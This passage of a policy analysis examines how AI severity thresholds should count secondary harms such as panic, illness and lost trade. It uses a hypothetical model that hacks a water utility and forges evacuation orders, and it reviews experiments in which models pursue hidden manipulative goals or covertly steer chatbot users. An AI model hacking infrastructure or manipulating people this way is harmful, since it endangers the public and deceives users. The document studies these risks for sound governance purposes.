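| No AI | Everything that AI changes | Harder to estimate as AI becomes part of ordinary work and crime |
| Older AI | The step from the last model to this one | Many small steps can add up to a large one |
| Other available models | What this release changes today | Each company can point to another company's model |
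| A competent human | What automation adds to skilled labour | Skilled people may be too few or too expensive to do the same damage |

Companies mix these comparisons. Google measures its capability thresholds against a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI measures new risks against a baseline of the tools available in about 2021, but may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

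*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews company policies and finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. It also examines how risk can build up unnoticed if developers move towards baselines that include existing AI. If six successive models each add 10 expected deaths, each release is measured as adding only 10, even though the total after the sixth is 60 higher than it would be without AI.

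Comparing models with their rivals creates a related problem. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says it is generally sensible to measure how much a model increases risk, but reports that some companies, including OpenAI, now allow themselves to relax safeguards in response to rivals. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its own release added no harm because the other model was available anyway, even though the two releases together added all of the harm.

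The same reasoning applies to models whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal if a model only copies abilities that are already cheap and accessible, and it recommends lighter testing for models well below the best closed ones. But it finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what is already available, and that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow.

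For a capability threshold, the best default comparison is with a world without AI, because that baseline doesn't shift when somebody releases another model. Comparisons with rival models can still inform what a company does once its model reaches the threshold. A comparison with humans should include only people who would plausibly have done the same thing. A skilled forger could write a million individually tailored notices, but hardly anyone would pay for the years of work.

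### Multiplying the steps in a chain

Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the resulting harm. They break down the probability by the steps of an attack, which succeeds only if every necessary step does.

For the water utility, suppose the model has a 30% chance of breaking in. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the water fails. If the water fails, there is a 40% chance that a forged evacuation order reaches residents through a channel they trust. If the order reaches them, there is a 50% chance that large numbers of them leave. The chance of the whole chain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 3%.

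Each of these probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps. People are more likely to obey an evacuation order when their taps are dry, so the usual rate of obedience would be too low an estimate for that step. If there are several independent routes to the same result, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that they all fail. For example, if a forged text message has a 30% chance of reaching residents and a hacked siren system has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one reaches them is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

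The uncertainty multiplies too. Suppose the plausible ranges for the four steps are 10–50%, 30–70%, 20–60% and 20–80%. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.12% and multiplying the highest gives 16.8%, which is 140 times as much. The steps are unlikely to all be at their extremes, so analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each result occurs. But an expert who is pessimistic about everything tends to err in the same direction on every step, so Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert.

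In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing and the disruption of infrastructure. In seven of them, the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected annual losses above a baseline with little or no AI. Most of the estimates came from a language model prompted to play five security experts. For one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, the researchers also consulted nine human experts.

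The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk differed in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and Koessler and colleagues recommend that estimates of AI risk inform decisions but not determine them.

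The experts disagreed most about quantities. This makes secondary harm harder to forecast, because a forecast has to estimate how many people would flee, fall ill or stop shopping.

An analyst also has to decide where to end the chain. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. In the water utility case, the analyst can estimate road deaths from records of past evacuations, and the first year's lost trade from economic models. But suppose somebody argues that distrust of the utility will spread to the health service and lead people to refuse vaccines. If the analyst guesses a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, that adds 100 expected deaths, far more than the attack itself caused. A guess of 0.1% would add only 10.

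A reasonable rule is to estimate harm only up to the last step supported by a comparable past event, an experiment or usable data, and to list later effects without a number. This will leave out some real harm, but otherwise the least supported guess in the chain could determine the severity level.

### Secondary loss in information security

Many businesses already estimate the harm from other people's reactions separately from the direct harm when they analyse cyber risk, using a method called FAIR. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) distinguishes primary loss, which results directly from an event, from secondary loss, which usually results from the reactions of customers, regulators, investors or the surrounding community.

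FAIR analysts estimate the frequency and magnitude of secondary loss. Frequency is the percentage of events that provoke such a reaction, and magnitude is how much the reaction costs when it happens.

Suppose an attack like the one on the water utility happens once every 20 years, a 5% chance each year. The expected primary loss from its $300 million of property damage is $15 million a year. If 80% of such attacks cause panic that leads to $2.5 billion of lost trade, the expected secondary loss is 0.05 × 0.8 × $2.5 billion, or $100 million a year. If only 20% do, it is $25 million. An analyst who assumed that every attack causes panic would get $125 million, so estimating how often panic follows helps avoid exaggerating the loss.

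FAIR needs a large change before it can be used for a public AI severity threshold, which would have to count losses to everyone. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a published standard for the method, measures every loss from the viewpoint of the organisation that owns the damaged asset. When criminals steal card details from a payment company, for example, the customers' own losses count only if they lead to a loss for the company, perhaps through a lawsuit. By that standard, the restaurants' lost trade wouldn't count against the water utility unless the restaurants sued.

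FAIR users don't fully agree on what makes a loss secondary. Osama, in *Second Thoughts on Secondary Loss in FAIR. What Are Your Thoughts?*, argues that the real difference is frequency, with primary losses occurring in every event and secondary losses only in some. By that definition, distress that followed every attack would be primary. For AI thresholds, it's better to treat such distress as secondary and estimate its frequency separately.

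### Legal limits on remote effects

Courts have long had to decide how far responsibility extends along a chain of events. They usually start with the "but-for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. On its own, that test is too broad, because almost everything that happens after a disaster would have gone differently without it. It can also be too narrow. If two arsonists each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, the test finds that neither caused the loss, because the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway.

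Legal systems therefore use further tests, which vary between jurisdictions. The table shows how each would probably apply to public panic.

| Test | What a court decides | Likely result for panic |
|---|---|---|
| Material contribution | Whether the act played more than a trivial part, even alongside other causes | Includes panic that a forged order clearly helped to cause |
| Foreseeability | Whether a reasonable person could have expected this kind of harm | Includes crashes on crowded roads, but perhaps not a business that fails two years later |
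| Intervening act | Whether a later, independent act took over as the cause | Includes people who flee, but perhaps not the victims of a looter |

SB 53 already refers to material contribution. By itself, that test does little to limit secondary harm, since a dramatic attack contributes materially to nearly every reaction that follows. A foreseeability test excludes more, but it will exclude less as researchers publish more about how people behave in disasters. The test of intervening acts suits forged warnings well, because courts tend not to treat a natural response to danger as breaking the chain of causation, and a resident who obeys a forged evacuation order is responding as the forger intended.

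One American case involved all three kinds of secondary harm. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the owner wanted to restart the plant's undamaged reactor. A residents' group argued that this would cause severe anxiety, reduce confidence in community institutions, and give the area a reputation as a bad place for business, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider these harms. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the commission did not have to.

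The case concerned which effects an agency must study under federal environmental law, not who must pay for them. The Court held that an effect needs a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. The alleged illness would result from the restart only through the risk of another accident and the residents' perception of that risk, and the Court found this causal chain too long, regardless of how serious the harm was.

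However, the Court emphasised that the effects of an actual accident would be "an entirely different case". *Psychological harm after PANE*, a legal article on the decision, even argues that the opinion supports a general duty on federal agencies to consider the psychological effects of their actions.

The Court's distinction would be useful in an AI threshold. Analysts would count reactions to an attack that took place, but not public anxiety that a powerful model might one day attack something. Without this limit, alarming news about AI could make a model's risk look severe. Forged warnings would still count, because somebody actually sent them.

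More recently, American judges have largely left agencies to decide which effects to count. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on how far "upstream" and "downstream" a licensing agency had to study the effects of a new railway for crude oil, as Ruhl (2025) explains in *NEPA, Supreme Court base here. The Eagle (County) has landed*. The Court held that agencies deserve "substantial deference" on the scope of such studies, according to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). If courts treated AI regulators the same way, the regulator would largely decide how far to trace a model's harms, so legislators who care about the answer should write it into the law.

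Legal responsibility and added harm also serve different purposes. If a model's warnings caused deaths, but human criminals would have sent equally effective warnings anyway, the model added no harm. The fact that its warnings caused the deaths may still matter a great deal in court, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change.

### Added harm in the water utility case

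The figures in this calculation are assumptions chosen to show the method. They cover only harm from people's reactions, so they leave out the 12 people the water failure killed directly.

| Assumed scenario | Deaths on the roads | Lasting distress | Lost trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack without forged warnings | 4 | 6,000 people | $1.6 billion |
| Hack with warnings from human forgers | 8 | 8,000 people | $2.2 billion |
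| Hack with warnings from the model | 10 | 9,000 people | $2.5 billion |

The model's forged warnings add 6 deaths, 3,000 people in distress and $0.9 billion of lost trade compared with no forged warnings. Human forgers would have caused two thirds of that harm, so the model's writing ability adds the remaining third, or 2 deaths, 1,000 people in distress and $0.3 billion of lost trade. The model adds no harm compared with another available model that writes equally well.

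The two-thirds share is the weakest number here. The model's writing ability would add 4 deaths if human forgers would have achieved only one third of the effect, and none if they would have matched the model. Experiments comparing human and model messages could narrow this range, though they can't reproduce a city with no water. These amounts also assume that an attack takes place, so a developer would have to multiply them by the attack's probability to get expected harm.

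Total harm and added harm need separate tests, as the example shows once the count includes the 42 people whom the water failure killed or seriously injured. The attack causes 46 deaths and serious injuries without forged warnings, exactly 50 with warnings from human forgers, and 52 with warnings from the model. California's threshold is more than 50, so the attack counts as severe only because of the model's writing ability. That ability accounts for just 2 of the 52, so it would be absurd to attribute the whole attack to persuasion.

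The model also carried out the hack. Compared with a world in which nobody attacked the utility, it added all 52.

### One loss with two causes

To divide the loss between the hack and the forged warnings, suppose also that the warnings alone, with the water still running, would have caused 2 deaths, 1,000 cases of lasting distress and $0.3 billion of lost trade. Many residents would have turned on a tap and stopped worrying.

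| Reactions | Deaths | Lasting distress | Lost trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided by preventing the hack | 8 | 8,000 people | $2.2 billion |
| Avoided by preventing the warnings | 6 | 3,000 people | $0.9 billion |
| Sum of these two rows | 14 | 11,000 people | $3.1 billion |
| Actual total | 10 | 9,000 people | $2.5 billion |

If a company's cybersecurity team reports the 8 deaths and its manipulation team reports the 6, the total is 14, although only 10 people died on the roads. Both teams counted the 4 deaths that would not have happened without both causes.

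One solution is to attribute all the harm to the event that started the chain. The hack then counts for all 10 deaths and the warnings for none. This is simple and prevents double counting, but it hides the contribution of the warnings. The result also depends on timing, because the warnings would count for all 10 deaths if the model had sent them an hour before the hack.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint result by averaging what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. For two causes, where v is the harm from each combination, the formula is:

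Share of the hack = ½ × [v(hack) + v(both) − v(warnings)]

For deaths, this makes the hack's share ½ × (4 + 10 − 2), or 6, and the same calculation makes the warnings' share 4. The hack's share of the other losses is 7,000 people in distress and $1.9 billion, and the warnings' share is 2,000 people and $0.6 billion. The shares always add up to the total.

Murray and colleagues use Shapley values in their cyberattack models to show which factors drive the increase in risk. Because the factors are multiplied together, the researchers divide the logarithm of the increase among them. For example, if AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the damage from each by half, total harm triples. The number of attacks then accounts for log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 63%, of the increase on the log scale, and the damage per attack accounts for the other 37%.

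The drawback is that analysts must estimate many scenarios. Two causes require three combinations, but ten require 1,023, most of which will never have happened. Analysts can also miss a severe event if they compare each Shapley share with the threshold separately. If the threshold for lost trade were $2 billion, the combined loss of $2.5 billion would be severe, but the hack's share of $1.9 billion and the warnings' share of $0.6 billion would both fall below the threshold.

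For a severity threshold, the best approach is to score the combined scenario once, without dividing it between risk categories. A company would record the attack under one category, cross-reference it under the other, and compare the total with its thresholds. It could then use Shapley shares to report how much each category contributes across many scenarios.

The figures for harm avoided still matter when the company chooses safeguards. Preventing the hack would have saved 8 of the 10 people who died on the roads, and preventing the warnings would have saved 6. Both teams therefore have good reason to act, even though their figures add up to 14, more than the number of people who died.

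## Why persuasion is the hard case and how it could be scored

A model that finds flaws in software can do serious damage only where there is software to break. Persuasion has no such boundary. An attacker may need to talk a technician out of a password, a supplier into shipping a chemical, or a whole town into leaving home, so a persuasive model could play some part in almost any disaster. Opponents of counting secondary harm can use this fact to build an inflation argument:

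1. Persuasion can contribute to almost any harm that depends on what people do.
2. Secondary harm depends on what people do, and it is often very large.
3. If a model could contribute to a harm, all of that harm counts towards the model's severity score.
4. Therefore a persuasive model crosses any severity threshold that counts secondary harm.

The first two premises are roughly right, but the third is false. Telephones contribute to many frauds, yet nobody attributes all of them to a new telephone exchange, because most would happen without it. A persuasive model could likewise contribute to thousands of harms while making only a few of them more likely or worse, and its expected added harm comes from those few.

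Premise 3 would make even a threshold that left out secondary harms, such as panic and lost trade, too easy to cross. A persuasive model might talk somebody into poisoning a reservoir, and the deaths would be direct harm. If a possible contribution were enough, the model would cross a threshold that counted only deaths.

Analysts who reject the premise still have to estimate added harm, and one unsupported guess about a remote catastrophe can bring the inflation back.

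### OpenAI's changing treatment of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked (OpenAI, 2023). A model would reach the top level, "Critical", by producing content strong enough to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interests, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The level below, "High", roughly matched the skill of someone who could change opinion across a country.

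OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. It said the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion didn't fit the criteria. The most likely obstacle is the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

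*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. This describes the framework fairly, although OpenAI kept other controls.

thezvi found OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". The post accepts that much of the answer to persuasion has to come from society, but denies that this excuses the company. No society could adapt to a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* adds that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. thezvi also put the question to OpenAI's own o3 model, whose answer recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. That is a nice touch but not much evidence.

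The objection seems right about the extreme case. Tracking a level that no model has reached takes little effort, and OpenAI already keeps a tier for capabilities that don't yet meet all its criteria. But the objection doesn't show that ordinary persuasive ability should trigger the strictest safeguards. Some criticism of the rewrite also accepted its narrower structure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new structure more sensible than the old one but raised concerns about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

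Persuasion returned in 2026 as harmful manipulation, one of four systemic risks listed in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three. It describes its method for manipulation as early-stage and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The public document sets out three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it has only a paragraph on manipulation and no tiers, even though the EU's Code requires tiers for that risk.

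Monitoring can reveal the accounts, targets and timing that make up an influence campaign, which a laboratory test of one model can't, so there is a decent argument for relying on it. But monitoring starts only after release, and it can't cover a model whose weights someone has copied. It also gives OpenAI no estimate of the illness or lost trade that manipulation might cause, and a harm that nobody has estimated can't cross a severity threshold, however broadly the threshold defines harm.

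### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through interactions with people in high-stakes contexts, and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. The April 2026 version still calls the threshold exploratory.

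The inflation argument already fails under this wording, because a model doesn't qualify if it changes opinions but not actions, or changes actions only in trivial matters. The wording also requires additional harm, so it isn't enough that a model might have contributed to harm, although it's unclear whether the additional harm must itself be severe.

Google recommends the same level of security for a model at this threshold as for one at its cyberattack or weapons thresholds. It argues against a higher level because the harm would arrive more slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. For weapons risks that are significant but not severe, Google also has a lower tier with lighter precautions. It has no such tier for manipulation, so a model that could do moderate damage through persuasion falls under Google's wider responsibility policies instead.

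Slow harm can be as large as fast harm. A developer can't recall a stolen model, so slow damage can accumulate for years. Social defences also take time to build, and some, such as official corrections, work only while people trust officials. Google's reasoning still holds for an opinion campaign, which leaves people time to respond, but it fits forged evacuation orders poorly because they do their damage within hours.

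Google's threshold may not cover forged orders. It concerns changes that occur over the course of interactions with the model, and King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes it in terms of direct interactions between people and AI. In the water utility case, residents read a notice and got into their cars without ever interacting with the model that wrote it.

At a meeting in March 2026, companies that have signed the EU's Code discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, their examples included chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content, which would cover a forged notice. The scenarios are meant to guide how companies test their models, but the details were left for later work.

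At the next meeting, in July, the European Commission's AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessments and complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This would combine OpenAI's preference for monitoring with Google's for testing, which makes sense given the experimental results.

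### What the experiments measured

The study behind Google's threshold, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), is the broadest so far. It consisted of nine experiments on public policy, investment and health, using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Two thirds of the participants talked with the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a riskier fund. For half of this group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. The remaining third of participants read one-sided arguments on cards.

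Afterwards, the participants could act on their views by signing a petition, donating part of a $3 bonus to a charity, staking a bonus of about $1 on their investment plan, or trading some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictional.

The model beat the cards most clearly on investment, where it changed both people's beliefs and what they did with their bonus. On public policy, it changed beliefs and willingness to sign a petition but made no significant difference to donations. It did worst on health, where the model without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening views people already held.

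Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. These appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet in most comparisons the model changed about as many minds with the instructions as without them, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Manipulation may be wrong even when it fails, but a count of manipulative phrases is a poor measure of the harm it causes.

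*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversation was more persuasive than a written message on British political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion about 3 percentage points further than a single AI-written message, or 41% more, which implies effects of roughly 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

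Opinions are easier to change than behaviour, so experiments that measure behaviour are more useful for a severity threshold. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to support one of eight real petitions, in conversations averaging seven minutes. Compared with people who chatted about something neutral, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter a real name and email address.

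The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, we can't rule out a real link, but these results don't support using changed opinions as a proxy for changed behaviour. The effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. A dangerous model might therefore do more harm by getting people who are already frightened to act than by spreading fear to others.

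### Eight weeks in ordinary use

All these participants were paid to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

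| Treatment | Change in opinion | Change in support, as a yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

A developer who applied the second row to 10 million users would predict 2.1 million changed votes. The first row gives 100,000, with an uncertainty range from below zero to 370,000.

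Limited exposure is part of the explanation. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter it. When only a third of users had done so after five weeks, the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics to create more opportunities to raise it.

But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations for people who received at least one persuasive conversation because of the experiment. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more persuasion but weren't more persuaded. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open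 version.

Hidden persuasion also made the chatbot a less attractive product. Users rated it as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that persuaded more aggressively would probably have a larger effect and be more likely to get caught.

This is the best evidence that laboratory results overstate the danger from a chatbot in everyday use, but it doesn't settle the question of severity. The researchers deliberately kept the hidden instruction mild and did not train the model to be more persuasive, which may have weakened the effect. They also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which opinions change easily, which may have strengthened it. That issue, basic income, also differs from a contaminated reservoir because people with no running water would not need a chatbot to raise the subject.

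### From changed minds to a severity estimate

| Study | Reach in ordinary use | Behaviour | Serious harm | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Not measured | Small bonuses, petitions, requests for advice | None | Same session |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Not measured | Not measured | None | One month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Not measured | Real petitions, small donations | None | Same session |
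| Velez and colleagues | Measured, with paid use | Votes inferred from opinions | None | End of eight weeks |

The column for serious harm is empty and won't be filled soon. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing real harm to participants would be indefensible, so no ethical experiment can show a model persuading people into danger. They also leave out harm to whole societies and the use of AI to write material for other people's campaigns. King adds that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

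Analysts therefore have to connect an experiment to a harm through several separate estimates:

Added harm = N × r × (b₁ − b₀) × h

N is the population size, and r is the share of the population the message reaches. Of the people reached, the share who act on the message is b₁ with the model and b₀ with the chosen comparison. The expected harm for each extra person who acts is h.

Suppose the forged evacuation orders reach 400,000 of the water utility's 1 million customers. If 30% of those people drive away because of the model's version, and 20% would have done so because of a human forger's version, the model causes an extra 40,000 people to drive away. At one death for every 20,000 people who drive away, the added harm is 2 deaths, the same as in the earlier calculation. Compared with no forged orders, the added harm is 6 deaths.

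Persuasion experiments provide evidence about b₁ − b₀, but only for actions that take little effort. The result also depends on the comparison. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, most of a conversation's effect disappears when it is compared with a written AI message. Evidence about r has to come from field experiments or records of use. For h, analysts need data on evacuations, vaccine refusal or bank runs, which psychologists who study persuasion don't usually collect.

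### Five limits on the score

Five rules could keep secondary harm in a severity estimate without letting persuasion take credit for everything. Each has a cost.

The most powerful option is to require a named event or decision, such as a forged order, a bank run or a referendum. Analysts could then no longer blame a model for a general decline in public life. A slow campaign would still count if it led to a dated decision, such as a vote. But the rule would miss harms that have no date. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes major concern that generative AI is disrupting the income of journalists, artists and scientists whose work takes significant resources. If local newspapers close one by one over ten years, residents may know much less about their water company, but analysts will have no event to name.

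Analysts could also require evidence that people behaved differently. This rule would exclude brief alarm and bad survey results that nobody acts on. Applied literally, it would also exclude a resident who lies awake for a year, because the resident suffers a serious harm but does nothing a researcher could observe. Diagnosed illness or lasting impairment should therefore satisfy the rule as well. The rule would still miss distrust of emergency messages, which shows in behaviour only when the next emergency comes.

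Counting only added harm excludes fraud that criminals would have committed anyway. But if developers compare each model with the last one instead of with a world without AI, they would miss a gradual growth in persuasive ability.

A rule against counting the same loss twice matters more for persuasion than for other abilities, because so many attacks involve it. A criminal who tricks an employee into revealing a password has used manipulation to commit a cyberattack. Recording such losses under both manipulation and cyberattacks would inflate the total because persuasion is so common. If each loss is recorded only once, however, the manipulation entry may stay empty while manipulation helps cause most of the losses recorded elsewhere. Cross-references between entries would keep its role from being overlooked, as long as readers follow them.

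Finally, a developer could report secondary harm beside the direct score, with a grade for the evidence. Three grades would probably be enough.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Measured harm after a comparable event | Deaths among evacuated nursing home residents near Fukushima |
| Moderate | Measured behaviour, with harm inferred from it | Known death rates in evacuations, applied to an estimated number of drivers |
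| Weak | Opinions, simulations or expert judgment | Investors' reaction to a simulated dirty bomb |

Readers could then see a frightening guess without mistaking it for a finding. But a number beside the score won't affect decisions unless a rule links it to them. Strong and moderate estimates could count towards the threshold for their kind of harm, while weak ones appear only in the report.

That rule would reward companies for not studying persuasion, because a company with only weak evidence would have nothing that could trigger safeguards. The rule therefore also needs to require developers to look for better evidence by a fixed date whenever a weak estimate would cross a threshold if it were correct. This would be a much smaller burden than holding back a model, and it would apply mainly to the few estimates large enough to matter.

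### The limits applied to two cases

The first case is the water utility attack. The second is a popular chatbot that is good at changing minds but is not connected to any attack.

| Limit | Water utility attack | Persuasive chatbot with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Named event or decision | The hack and the forged orders | None, unless the developer names one |
| Changed behaviour or illness | Flight, illness and lost trade qualify, but not the fall in trust | Small actions in experiments |
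| Added harm | Everything for the model that carried out the attack, or 2 deaths, 1,000 illnesses and $0.3 billion for its writing ability | Depends mostly on reach |
| Each loss once | Under cyberattacks, with a cross-reference to manipulation | Under manipulation |
| Evidence before release | Moderate for road deaths, weak for illness, mixed for lost trade | Weak |

The attack's direct score is 42 deaths and serious injuries, which is below California's threshold. The ten road deaths also count because the evidence for them is moderate, and they raise the total to 52, which makes the scenario severe.

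The other secondary harms don't change that result before release. The forecast of 9,000 illnesses comes from a formula with untested weights, so it would appear in the report and the developer would have to look for better evidence. A year after a real attack, diagnoses could raise the evidence grade to strong. Lost trade comes to $0.5 billion under the strict definition of lost income, so lost trade and property damage together stay below $1 billion.

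Persuasion accounts for only part of the event's harm. If human hackers had broken into the utility and used the model only to write the notices, only the smaller figures in the table would count as harm from the model. Those deaths and financial losses are far below California's thresholds. The 1,000 illnesses might exceed the threshold of 50, though, if a disabling mental illness counts as a serious injury. A legislature that adds psychological injury to a threshold therefore needs to choose its number with cases like this in mind.

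According to the inflation argument, the chatbot with no attack would be charged with every bad election and every refused vaccine among its users. Under the limits, no harm is counted until somebody names a decision. Suppose the developer names a vaccination campaign. The chatbot has 10 million users, 2% of them ask it about the vaccine, and it talks an extra 5% of those people out of getting it, which leaves 10,000 more people unvaccinated. If one in 1,000 of them falls seriously ill as a result, the added harm is 10 serious illnesses.

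If 20% of users ask about the vaccine, the figure rises to 100, which is above 50. The model is equally persuasive in both versions, so a test of persuasive ability before release can't distinguish them. For this reason, Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people. They cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. The share of people who discuss these topics with Claude can be higher, because one person may have many conversations. At that rate, someone who has 80 conversations over two months would average 0.4 about elections.

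The 5% is also a guess. Hackenburg and colleagues name vaccination as one of the higher-stakes behaviours researchers haven't yet tested, so the estimate would get a weak grade. It couldn't trigger safeguards in either version, though in the second the developer would have to find out more.

The case is harder when there is no campaign or vote. Suppose the chatbot makes its users slightly more suspicious of every official source, year after year. This harm fails the first limit and may fail the second, and the evidence for it would be weak, yet it could be worse than the attack on the water utility. Any adjustment to the five limits that let this harm count would also bring back the inflation argument, because real slow harms are so vague that an analyst could invent a similar one.

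Slow persuasion needs separate monitoring instead. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion must show up in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can ask it the same questions every month and check whether its answers drift. Regulators could also repeat field experiments like theirs with newer models, and survey trust in specific institutions before and after a chatbot becomes popular in a region. A clear drift would justify an investigation long before anyone could estimate deaths or lost income. Monitoring is weakest for models that people download and run privately, because no company sees the conversations. Auditors can test the original version of such a model, but not the thousands of altered copies.
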